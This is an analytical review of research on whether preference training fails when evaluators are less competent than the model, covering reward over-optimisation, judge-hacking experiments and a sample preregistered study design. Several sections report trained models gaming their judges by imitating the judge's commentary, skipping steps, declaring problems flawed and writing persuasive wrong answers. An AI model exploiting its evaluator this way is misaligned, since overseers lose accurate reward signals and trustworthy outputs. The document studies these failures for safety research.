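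KL distance is a poor way to compare different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance and had the same effect on that score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

### Errors in copying the evaluator

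In this experiment the gold model supplied the judgments and also defined true quality, so the evaluator was never wrong. Quality fell only because the smaller reward models reproduced its judgments imperfectly. Gao and colleagues note that people may also choose answers that only appear to be what they want, a problem their experiment does not include. Their curves therefore measure the effect of the reward model's errors, not the evaluator errors that the breakdown claim is about.

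The distinction affects what developers can do about a decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if α and β stayed constant, dividing training into k rounds, with fresh judgments and a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gain. At the reinforcement learning peak in the first column of the table, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to about 3.2. This works because each new reward model learns from judgments on the current model's answers. If the evaluators prefer persuasive wrong answers, each new reward model will learn that preference.

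In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, the best possible gain grows roughly in proportion to the square root of log M or of the KL distance, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Developers should therefore let the KL distance grow only as fast as log M, because training more than that risks over-optimisation and training less wastes some of the data.

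They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew very slowly with M, as predicted. The logarithm of M fitted the results almost as well as the square root of that logarithm, and slightly better when the smallest reward model learned from noisy judgments, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model. The noise in the judgments was random error around the gold model's scores, so the results do not show how much data would help if evaluators shared a mistake.

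### Does a larger model over-optimise sooner?

Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The results were similar whether the reward model had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to peak sooner, as it might if preference training fails once a model is too capable for its evaluator.

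This is weak evidence against the idea that capability alone makes over-optimisation worse. A comparison of two sizes cannot reveal a threshold, and both models are small by current standards. Pan and colleagues found sudden failures in more capable agents in some of their simulated environments. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

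### A weaker judge training a stronger model

A Google DeepMind experiment comes much closer to the breakdown claim, because its evaluator makes real mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult competition-style maths problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose weights stayed fixed. It read each problem and the visible solution, but not the trained model's private reasoning, and decided whether the final answer was right. The reward was the fraction of eight such verdicts that marked the answer correct.

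The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except that they trained another copy of the model directly on them for comparison. In a third arrangement, which they call debate, the judge also read a critique of each solution. The same model wrote the solutions and the critiques, and it earned reward as critic whenever the judge rejected a solution.

Under the judge alone, the reward rose throughout training. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (the Matthews coefficient) fell steadily, while accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. The peaks on problems that the model had not trained on were:

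| Training signal | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The rise in accuracy is unlikely to explain the fall in the coefficient. If a judge consistently approved 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the coefficient would fall only from 0.53 to 0.52 as accuracy rose from 66% to 73%.

The order of events fits the covariance result, since the correlation between reward and quality has to fall before quality can peak. The covariance that matters compares different answers to the same problem, so it would be a mistake to keep training until the judge's overall correlation reaches zero. If a judge gives higher scores on problems the model usually gets right, its scores can correlate positively with quality over the whole set, even if it scores wrong answers above right ones on each problem.

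The trained model learned to write in an authoritative tone, skip steps, declare problems flawed and include text that imitated the judge's commentary. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such imitations. The judge's parameters never changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Some of these tricks would probably not work on a person, so the speed of the decline may be due more to the judge being a language model than to its being a weak evaluator.

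### The model passed its judge

These results count against the ceiling version. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems when it tried them itself. The judge-trained model started slightly below that level and reached 72.6% with no reward for correct answers. Training on correct answers achieved 77.3%, so the judge-trained model covered just over half of the distance between the judge's score and that result. Weak-to-strong studies have also found models that outperform their supervisors.

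The six-point margin is probably slightly overstated. Kenton and colleagues identified each run's peak from accuracy on the test problems, which tends to select points where the model scored well by chance. The model also lost reward when its final answer was not in the required format, so some of the early improvement could have come from better formatting. Neither effect is likely to explain the whole margin. The ceiling version sets a limit at every stage of training, so the later decline does not make it consistent with the earlier peak.

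The decline still matters to developers because they could not have found the peak without the correct answers. The reward kept rising after the peak, and Kenton and colleagues describe the losses from training too long as significant. Anyone who cites the 72.6% as grounds for optimism should explain how a developer would know when to stop training.

### Weaker judges and other formats

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The model learned to exploit this weaker judge faster. This agrees with the widening version, which predicts more damage from less competent evaluators. But the experiment compared only two levels of competence, and the researchers reported correlation and accuracy instead of the rise in false approval that the widening version describes.

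Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. With the weakened judge, one critique slowed the decline, and letting the solution's author reply slowed it further. With both, accuracy nearly matched the standard judge's with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, the standard judge gained nothing from the reply.

Kenton and colleagues tried to make judging easier by showing the judge two solutions and rewarding only the one it preferred. The model exploited the judge faster than when the judge read single solutions. They think the comparison made training more efficient at pleasing the judge without making the judge better at recognising correct answers. This is worrying for preference training, which usually relies on pairs, but the result comes from a preliminary run that measured performance only on the training problems. Asking for numbered steps also failed, as performance peaked lower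 and declined faster.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. The copy trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. For the copy trained with the judge, the difference in reward was much smaller. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning maths, perhaps because a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem. This result suggests that habits of exploiting an evaluator can carry over to new problems, much as optimists hope good habits will carry over from easy tasks to hard ones.

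### How far to trust the debate result

Debate raised peak accuracy by only two points, but it kept accuracy close to its peak for much longer. The researchers report a 99.9% probability that debate's peak accuracy was higher, but they admit this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The 77.3% for correct answers comes from a single run, so their estimate that debate recovered 45% of the missing accuracy is also rough.

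Debate also needed a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long arguments, and accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

Kenton and colleagues list further limitations. They tested only maths, where a judge can compare an argument with a definite answer, and persuasion may be harder to resist on subjective tasks. They checked only whether final answers were right, so some correct answers may rest on bad reasoning. The judge and the trained model were also similar systems, and people overseeing a superhuman model might face quite different failures. The researchers do not know exactly why debate kept the judge's verdicts more accurate.

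### When verdicts get worse but answers improve

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a similar experiment, which trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition maths problems with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. The accuracy of the proposed solutions rose in every run, including the one with the judge alone. In a longer form of debate, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language.

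The model kept improving while its judge got worse, which is possible as long as the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If the reward is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the covariance between reward and correctness on a single problem is p(1 − p)(t − f), where p is the share of answers that are right, t is the share of right answers the judge approves, and f is the share of wrong answers it approves. Suppose 80% of answers are right, and the judge approves 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Only 35% of its verdicts are correct, but right answers still earn more reward on average, so training still improves the model. A judge that approved 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones would give the same covariance. A harsh judge can lower both t and f without eliminating the difference between them.

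Kenton and colleagues suggest that the easier problems in the study by Wells and colleagues partly explain the contrast. The starting model could already solve most of them, and limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens left it something to learn. Accuracy under the judge alone might also have peaked later if training had continued. Wells and colleagues used only one random seed and spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the judge alone. They decline to claim that either method is better.

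A smaller test is closer to the result from Google DeepMind. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) let a judge choose among up to 20 attempts at each of ten coding questions. As the number of attempts grew, the judge approved more of the chosen answers, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic removed the effect. Ten questions are too few to show how common the effect is.

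### Is a fixed evaluator enough to cause a decline?

In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single model learned to exploit the judge in every arrangement they tried. They suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will exploit its flaws unless developers add something to prevent it. This differs from the breakdown claim because they attribute the failure to the evaluator being fixed, rather than incompetent.

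The covariance result makes the suggestion easier to assess. With enough training, the model writes only the answers that the evaluator likes best. Quality therefore declines if those answers are worse than the ones at the peak, which may happen even when the evaluator is nearly always right. But fewer errors may persuade a more competent evaluator, and the starting model may write those errors so rarely that no realistic amount of training makes them common.

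"Strong" is as vague here as "fails" was in the original claim. Accuracy never peaked in the judge-only run by Wells and colleagues, but this does not refute the suggestion, because nobody specified how much optimisation counts as strong. A testable version would name an evaluator and a training method, and predict that accuracy will have fallen below its peak by the time training reaches a stated KL distance. If accuracy were still rising at that distance, the prediction would be false.

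## How the gap changes as tasks get harder

Kenton et al. and Wells et al. mostly kept their problems fixed and tracked what changed during training. The breakdown claim is more often about what happens when developers train as usual but the tasks become too hard to judge. To test this, researchers would sort tasks by difficulty before training, hold the training method and KL distance fixed, and measure how much preference training raised false approval at each difficulty level.

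### Three possible curves

Suppose there are five levels, and evaluator competence falls from 90% on the easiest tasks to 60% on the hardest. Here are three ways that D, the rise in false approval that preference training causes, could vary across the levels, in percentage points:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Steady widening | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
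| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

If the curve is flat, preference training makes wrong answers slightly more persuasive no matter how good the evaluators are at the task. That would refute the widening version, which predicts something like the second row. The threshold version predicts a jump in the whole gap. The most obvious way for that to happen is a jump in false approval, so its defenders should expect something like the last row.

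The average over all levels is 6 points for steady widening and 5.2 for the threshold curve, so the two would be hard to distinguish in a study that reported only that average. The difference would matter to developers because results on moderately hard tasks help predict results on harder ones if the gap widens steadily. Under the threshold curve, training looks almost harmless at three levels before D rises by 15 points over the next two.

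### Telling the curves apart

Researchers can check whether D rises with difficulty by fitting a formula to the false approval rates of the preference-trained model and the copy trained on true quality:

F = a + b × L + d × T + e × L × T

L is the level, from 1 to 5, and T is 1 for the model trained on preferences and 0 for the copy. The coefficient b measures how much harder errors are to notice at each higher level, regardless of training. The interaction term, e, is the number of extra points of false approval that preference training adds with each level. It is 0 for the flat curve and 3 for steady widening, and its best-fitting value for the threshold curve is 4.1. A positive e is therefore evidence against the flat curve, but it does not show whether the gap widens steadily.

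A change-point fit looks for a bend:

D = a up to level κ, and a + s × (L − κ) above it

Researchers try different values of κ and keep the one that fits best. For the threshold curve, the best fit bends at about level 2.8, after which D rises by 7.5 points per level. This bent line is off by at most 0.4 points, while the best straight line is off by up to 4.2. For steady widening, a bent line fits no better than a straight one.

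An error of 4.2 points is easy to miss in a real study. If evaluators judge 400 wrong outputs from each model at each level and approve about 40% of them, each value of D has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The interaction term would have a standard error of about 1.1, so a value of 3 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But if the threshold curve were correct, fewer than half of such studies would find significant evidence of a bend. With 1,600 wrong outputs from each model at each level, most studies would find it.

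Even then, five levels could show that the curve bends but not how sharply, because a smooth curve that steepens gradually fits the threshold row to within 1.2 points. With only levels 1, 3 and 5, the threshold values are 0, 1 and 16. The bent line has three adjustable numbers, so it fits these three values exactly, and no data would be left to test whether its shape is right.

Easy levels require large samples to measure. If a model gets 90% of the easiest tasks right, researchers need 4,000 of its outputs to find 400 wrong ones.

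Researchers must also choose the units in advance. Suppose training raises false approval from 10% to 20% on easy tasks and from 40% to 60% on hard ones. In percentage points, the rise is twice as large on the hard tasks. In odds (the share approved divided by the share rejected), training multiplies false approval by 2.25 in both cases. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no data, uses odds, so it would find no interaction between training and difficulty here. The version of the claim that predicts a widening gap uses percentage points, so a null result from logistic regression would not refute it.

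### A gap that widens without any training

It is tempting to skip all this and plot the raw gap against difficulty. But the gap depends on the share of correct answers, so it can rise from level to level even if the evaluators are equally good at all of them and nobody has trained the model. Suppose evaluators always approve 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
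|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Share approved | 75% | 67.5% | 60% | 52.5% | 45% |
| Gap, in points | −15 | −7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |

This looks just like steady widening, although only the model's accuracy differs between levels.

The remedy is to measure each level before and after training and look at the change. If training did nothing in this example, the change would be zero at every level.

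Comparing false approval rates is safer still than comparing gaps, because the gap also changes if training improves accuracy more at some difficulty levels than at others. Researchers also need these rates from before training, because evaluators usually miss more errors on hard tasks even then.

### How much a weak evaluator can teach

Most of the relevant experiments keep the tasks the same and vary the evaluator. The best known is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the 2023 work in which OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on the judgments of smaller ones. It measures success by the performance gap recovered:

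performance gap recovered = (trained model − evaluator) / (model trained on correct labels − evaluator)

Each term on the right is an accuracy. If the evaluator scores 60%, the model it trained scores 70% and a copy trained on correct labels scores 80%, the model has recovered 50% of the gap. The "gap" in this name is the difference in accuracy between a weak evaluator and a strong model, not the difference between rated and true quality.

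The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Performance gap recovered | As the trained model gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak evaluators, and often over 50% for the largest models | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest evaluators, but sometimes over 40% when the evaluator was not far behind | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Stays low |

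The chess results fit the breakdown claim, since training recovers less as the model outgrows its evaluator. The language results show the opposite trend. OpenAI also improved on ordinary training by rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the evaluator. This raised recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest evaluator and the largest model. Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the one that judged it, helped with chess but not with predicting preferences.

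A model's shortfall can still grow as the evaluator gets less accurate, even if the recovery rate stays constant. If the copy trained on correct labels scores 90% and training always recovers half of the distance between the evaluator's score and that 90%, an 80% evaluator produces a model that scores 85%, which is 5 points short. A 60% evaluator produces one that scores 75%, which is 15 points short.

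*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also describes a rise and fall like the one reinforcement learning can cause, but in training that didn't use it. When the evaluator was much weaker than the model, the model's accuracy at predicting preferences often rose at first, then dropped before the end of the first pass through the training data, but it typically kept rising when the two were closer in ability.

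### Leike's reading of the result

Leike, who worked on the study, said he did not care that much about the language questions and cared more about predicting preferences, because that is what a reward model does. He argued that if people eventually become weak evaluators and the same result holds for them, they will end up with strong models that perform far below their ability. He called this "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale".

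He added that people differ from small models, so this is only an argument by analogy. He also said people were not yet weak evaluators, since they could usually tell whether an answer from ChatGPT or Claude was good.

That reading is fair, but the evidence is narrow. Leike describes a model that hardly improves on its evaluator, which is close to what the ceiling version predicts. That outcome does not involve errors that become harder to notice. OpenAI trained no model against the reward model, so the study contains no false approval rates. The "correct" labels in this task were also people's own preferences, so a low recovery rate shows that the strong model predicted those preferences poorly. It is not evidence about cases where people prefer the wrong answer.

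### Newer work on weak evaluators

Later experiments with reward models recovered more than 10% of the gap. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used evaluators with 1 to 2 billion parameters to train reward models with 8 billion, on three sets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. With Llama models, ordinary training recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap on new examples from the same set. A figure over 100% means the model did better than the copy trained on people's labels.

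With Qwen models, the figures ran from −89% to about 1,000%. The highest came from an improvement of only 0.8 points, because the measure divides the improvement by the difference in accuracy between the evaluator and the copy trained on people's labels, and the copy was less than 0.1 points more accurate. The measure is useless when that difference is so small. Researchers should report it only when the evaluator is clearly weaker than the copy, and alongside the three accuracies.

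Le and colleagues mainly studied how reward models perform on preference sets they were not trained on. Ordinary training left the models an average of 1.0 point short of the ceiling on the set they had trained on and 6.4 points short on the others. About 5.2 of those 6.4 points remained when the labels came from people, although the title suggests that weak evaluators are to blame. The trained models also beat their weak evaluators in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar sets. Most of the shortfall on the other sets came from moving between datasets, which would be a problem even with excellent evaluators. The sets differ in their prompts, their style and the rules their annotators followed, so they do not form a scale of difficulty.

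In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a very small model on a sample of human choices, then used it to label pairs of answers. Larger models trained on only the 30% of pairs where the small model was most confident did better than models trained on human labels for every pair. The method they recommend keeps every pair but gives more weight to those where the small model is more confident. A pair labelled with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.9, and one labelled with 60% confidence has a weight of 0.2.

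This makes weak evaluators look more useful than their average accuracy suggests, as long as they are more confident when they are right. The method handles persuasive errors badly, since an evaluator may be most confident when an answer misleads it. Afzali and colleagues could not have detected this problem, because they scored the trained models with another reward model instead of a measure of correctness. They also ran each experiment only once, because of the cost.

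### What happened to false approval

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* comes closer to testing the widening version, because it reports false approval for judges of different strengths. In one part of the study, a model with half a billion parameters learned school maths from three Qwen judges. Competence here is how often a judge gives a right answer a higher score than a wrong one, measured before training:

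| Judge's parameters | Competence | False approval before | False approval late in training | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 45% | 99% | 54 |
| 3 billion | 84% | 27% | 86% | 60 |
| 7 billion | 89% | 16% | 47% | 31 |

Taken literally, the widening version fails here, because false approval rose by more percentage points with the middle judge than with the weakest one. But the weakest judge already approved 45% of wrong answers, so its rate could rise by at most 55 points. As a share of the largest possible rise, the increases were 98% for the weakest judge, 82% for the middle one and 37% for the strongest, which is the order the widening version predicts. A defender who wants to use this measure should choose it before seeing the results.

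The rises are also not quite D. No judge gave verdicts on the study's copies rewarded for correct answers, so nobody can subtract the rise that any training would have caused. Kenton and colleagues found that the model learned to exploit a weakened judge faster, which points in the same direction but adds only one more comparison.

A Llama judge and an OLMo judge of similar size had almost the same competence, 84% and 83%, but training used up 67% of the available room with one and 85% with the other. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) suggests a possible reason. It proves, for a simple class of linear models, that an evaluator's value depends on which of its errors the trained model picks up, so accuracy alone does not determine how useful it is. Two judges can be wrong equally often even though one makes mistakes that are much easier to learn. Any curve plotted against competence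 will therefore have some scatter that larger samples won't remove.

### Competence or distance?

The claim that preference training fails "beyond" evaluator competence could mean that it fails when the evaluator is poor at the task, or when the model is far ahead of the evaluator. These two conditions usually occur together. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tries to separate them by comparing a half-billion-parameter model under the 3-billion judge with a 1.5-billion model under the 7-billion judge. The 3-billion judge was further ahead of its model, so if distance were what mattered, it should have taken at least as long to exploit. Instead, it was exploited 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion judge.

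This suggests that the judge's own competence matters more, but the evidence is thin. The study has only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model, but the breakdown claim is about models that are more capable than their evaluators. In the twelfth, a smaller judge was no easier to exploit than a comparison judge of the model's own size, but the smaller judge came from a different model family, which could have hidden an effect.

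### Evaluator accuracy and success at the task

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares four sources of reward for AI agents that operate a phone, and uses two sets of tasks, an easy one and a complete suite of 116. This makes it one of the few experiments to vary both evaluator strength and task difficulty, though only slightly.

| Source of reward | Accuracy of its verdicts | Success on easy tasks | Success on the full suite |
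|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Small differences in the accuracy of the verdicts were associated with large differences in success. In relative terms, success was 27% lower with the worst source of reward than with the best on the easy tasks, and 28% lower on the full suite, so weaker evaluators did not clearly reduce success proportionally more when the tasks were harder. But two sets of tasks are too few to establish how the gap changes with difficulty, and success rates do not measure whether the remaining failures became harder to notice.

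GPT-5.2 and Qwen had the same accuracy but made different mistakes. GPT-5.2's approvals were more often correct, and the agent it trained did slightly better. That fits the view that false approvals do more harm than false rejections, though the difference is small.

### A threshold that depends on the measure

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that debate helps when the judge is "above a capabilities threshold". In their paper, they give figures that make this threshold hard to locate. Here is how often each judge could solve the tasks itself:

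| Judge | Task | Solves alone | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | No |
| Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 29% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 13% | Yes |

Debate helped on the logic puzzles, even though they were much harder for their judges than the programming tasks were for theirs. So debate doesn't need a judge who can solve about 60% of the problems, as the programming tasks alone might suggest.

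According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. After hearing a critic, the gpt-oss judge began to summarise the argument instead of testing it. It did its own checking in only 16 to 31% of its correct verdicts, compared with 67 to 82% when it heard only from the answer's author.

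This explanation rests on five pairings, and they acknowledge that it is a hypothesis. They also trained no models on the verdicts, so the results measure the judges' accuracy but not the effect of training. Still, anyone who proposes a threshold should be wary if it was found in only one subject and on one measure of competence, because it may disappear if either changes.

### Training on easy tasks, testing on hard ones

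Another group of experiments varies task difficulty and leaves out the evaluator's mistakes. The model trains on reliable labels for easy tasks and must manage the hard ones without any labels. Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, list this easy-to-hard work as a kind of weak-to-strong generalisation, but it differs from experiments in which a weak evaluator gives wrong labels on the training tasks.

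The best-known results are encouraging. Hase and colleagues found that easy training data often worked nearly as well as hard data, and Sun and colleagues found that evaluators trained on easy problems stayed useful on harder ones. Later researchers disagree about how general these findings are.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) supports the optimistic view that training carries over to harder tasks. It tests procedures that can be drawn as networks of steps, and measures difficulty by counting the steps and the links between them. Models trained on problems with a combined total of 14 or fewer steps and links also improved on larger ones. Every training method except plain imitation of written examples produced this improvement, and reinforcement learning worked best. But when the same procedures appeared in a different form, training barely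 helped and sometimes hurt performance. A model can apparently cope with longer versions of a familiar problem and still fail when the problem looks different, and hard tasks in real work are often both longer and unfamiliar.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It compares five models, each trained with reinforcement learning on problems from one of five difficulty levels. Models trained on the hardest levels could still solve easy problems, but models trained on easier levels did not generalise to harder problems.

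*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) lists further studies in which hard training data worked better, including one where easy examples gave only minimal gains. It criticises earlier work, including that of Hase and Sun, for dividing tasks coarsely into easy and hard. The criticism is justified because two groups, like three levels, are too few to locate a threshold. If the benefit of easy data lasts for two levels and then vanishes, a study with one easy group and one hard group may find either success or failure, depending on where it separates them.

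Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the models had to learn. A model gains a lot of knowledge in pretraining, and a few easy examples may be enough to make it use that knowledge on hard questions. Easy examples are less likely to teach a method of reasoning that only hard problems require. If so, the optimists' results should hold best where the model learned the answer in pretraining and only has to be trained to give it. None of the experiments above tested this directly.

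These results are relevant to one premise of the breakdown argument, that good habits a model learns on easy tasks will not constrain its behavior on hard ones. They do not measure D, because a model trained on easy questions can answer more hard ones correctly while its remaining errors become more convincing. Evaluators in these studies were not asked to check whether this happened.

### Varying difficulty and evaluators together

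| Work | Difficulty varied? | Evaluator strength varied? | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | No | Yes | Models |
| *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* | No | Yes | Models |
| Le and colleagues | No, only the dataset | Barely | Models |
| Afzali and colleagues | No | Only by confidence | Models |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Two sets of tasks | Yes | Models and a rule |
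| Elasky and colleagues | Two subjects | Yes, without training | Models |
| Hase and colleagues | Yes | No | Nobody; answers were known |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | No | Models |
| *Rethinking RL Evaluation* | Yes | No | Not part of the comparison |
| Wen and colleagues | No | No | People |

None of these experiments varies both task difficulty and evaluator strength using human evaluators. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines how judges' accuracy changes as the capability gap between them and the stronger model grows, but its judges are also models, and it involves no training.

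When tasks get harder, evaluators become less competent, but the model also makes more errors and different kinds of errors. If D rises when only task difficulty is varied, either change could be responsible. Giving the same tasks to weaker evaluators avoids this problem but provides little evidence about hard tasks.

An experiment that varies both evaluator skill and task difficulty can check whether competence is the right scale. Suppose specialists judging level 5 tasks and novices judging level 2 tasks both have a competence of 70%. If preference training raises false approval by about 6 points in both cases, competence probably explains the effect, and we can learn something about hard tasks from cheap experiments with novices. If the rise is 6 points for the novices and 15 for the specialists, hard tasks carry another risk that experiments with weak evaluators on easy tasks cannot reproduce.

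The likely obstacle is the evaluators' time. If each of three grades of evaluator judged 400 wrong outputs from each of two models at each of five levels, they would make 12,000 judgments. At the ten minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed for each program, this would take 2,000 hours, not counting the time needed to judge correct outputs or supply the preferences for training. A smaller study with two levels and two grades of evaluator could not distinguish a threshold from steady widening of the gap, but it could show whether specialists on hard tasks and novices on easy ones give the same result.

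## Deciding in advance how a result will be read

Even a large experiment that varied both evaluators and tasks could fail to settle the dispute if each side interpreted the result differently afterwards. Researchers can guard against this with preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data that states what they will measure and which results would count for and against the claim. Barnett and colleagues complain that when they try to answer their critics, "there is no standard argument to respond to". A plan signed by people on both sides would give them a standard argument to answer, at least on whether preference training fails beyond evaluator competence.

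### A sample preregistration

The plan below is for the widening version. D is the part of the rise in false approval that preference training causes, in percentage points. W is D with the least competent evaluators minus D with the most competent. The numbers are only examples.

| Item | Registered wording | Escape route it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | W is at least 9 points. | Changing what "fails" means |
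| Tasks | 2,000 university physics questions. Two physicists have checked the answer key, and no evaluator sees it. | Swapping the tasks once the result is known |
| Competence | Three groups of evaluators pick the right answer in 90%, 75% and 60% of mixed pairs, to within 3 points. The team measures this before training, on the starting model's outputs. Every evaluator gets the full solution, textbooks and up to an hour. | Deciding from the result that the evaluators could judge the tasks after all |
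| Amount of training | RLHF continues to a KL distance of 20. There are five runs on each group's preferences and five on the answer key. Only the final model of each run counts. | Blaming too much or too little training |
| Hidden errors | The answer key alone decides which outputs are wrong. | Reading silence as concealment |
| Exclusions | The team drops a run only if its reward did not rise, and decides this before anyone sees a false approval rate. | Dropping runs that gave an unwelcome answer |
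| Methods | RLHF, RLAIF and direct preference optimisation all count as preference training, with judgments from paid annotators or from users. An AI assistant counts as part of the evaluator. Training on checkable answers does not count. | Renaming the method |
| Scope | The plan covers this model. A prediction about a more capable one needs its own plan and a named test score. | Moving the failure to a later model |

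A W of 9 points means 3 points of false approval for every 10 points of competence lost. If 40% of a model's outputs are wrong, training with the weakest evaluators would add 3.6 more wrongly approved outputs per 100 than training with the strongest. Someone who worries about rare but serious errors could argue for a smaller W, but only before training starts.

The team also needs to check the setup before training. A strong model, given exactly the text the trained model will receive, should be able to answer at least 90% of the questions. The reward model should rank right answers above wrong ones about as often as its evaluators do. These checks would have caught the missing stories in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. If any group already approves more than half of the starting model's wrong outputs, the team should choose other tasks, because false approval would have too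 little room to rise.

The line on methods matters because people disagree about which methods count. Chandna and colleagues consider feedback from annotators "importantly different from user feedback", and think standard RLHF uses annotator feedback. Anyone who agrees can leave user feedback out of the plan, but should then also leave out the failures of products trained on users' reactions, whichever side those failures seem to support.

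### How large the study has to be

Suppose evaluators approve 40% of one model's wrong outputs and 50% of another's. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the study's power), and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of wrong outputs they need from each model is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

The 1.96 sets the 5% risk and the 0.84 sets the 80% power. Slightly more exact formulas give about 390. Halving the difference to 5 points would roughly quadruple the number.

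W takes more data because it combines four false approval rates, each with its own sampling error. Detecting a W of 10 points would take about 770 wrong outputs for each rate.

Training is also partly random, so two runs with identical settings can produce different models. Judging more outputs from one run doesn't reduce this variation. Suppose false approval varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each group judges 1,000 wrong outputs from a single run on its preferences and 1,000 from the runs on the answer key, the 90% confidence interval for W will extend about 9 points either side of the estimate. Taking the 1,000 preference-trained outputs from five runs instead of one reduces this to about 6 points. The three groups would make 6,000 judgments of wrong outputs in total, which would take 1,000 hours at ten minutes each.

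### When a null result counts

A study that fails to find widening does not necessarily show that there is none. In *Equivalence Tests*, Daniël Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result, which a small sample can produce even when the effect is large.

In an equivalence test, researchers name the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Lakens cites a study in which people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments. In a larger replication, the 95 people in the control group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale and the 89 exposed to organic food averaged 5.22. This null result was informative because the data ruled out a difference of 0.384 points or more.

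The widening version predicts a positive W, so researchers need only the upper half of the equivalence test. With an interval of 6 points either side, they would read the results like this:

| Observed W | 90% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 to 18 | Supports widening |
| 5 | −1 to 11 | Undecided |
| 1 | −5 to 7 | Refutes the registered claim |

A larger study might find a W of 4 with an interval from 1 to 7. Widening would then be real but smaller than the plan required, and the registered claim would still be false.

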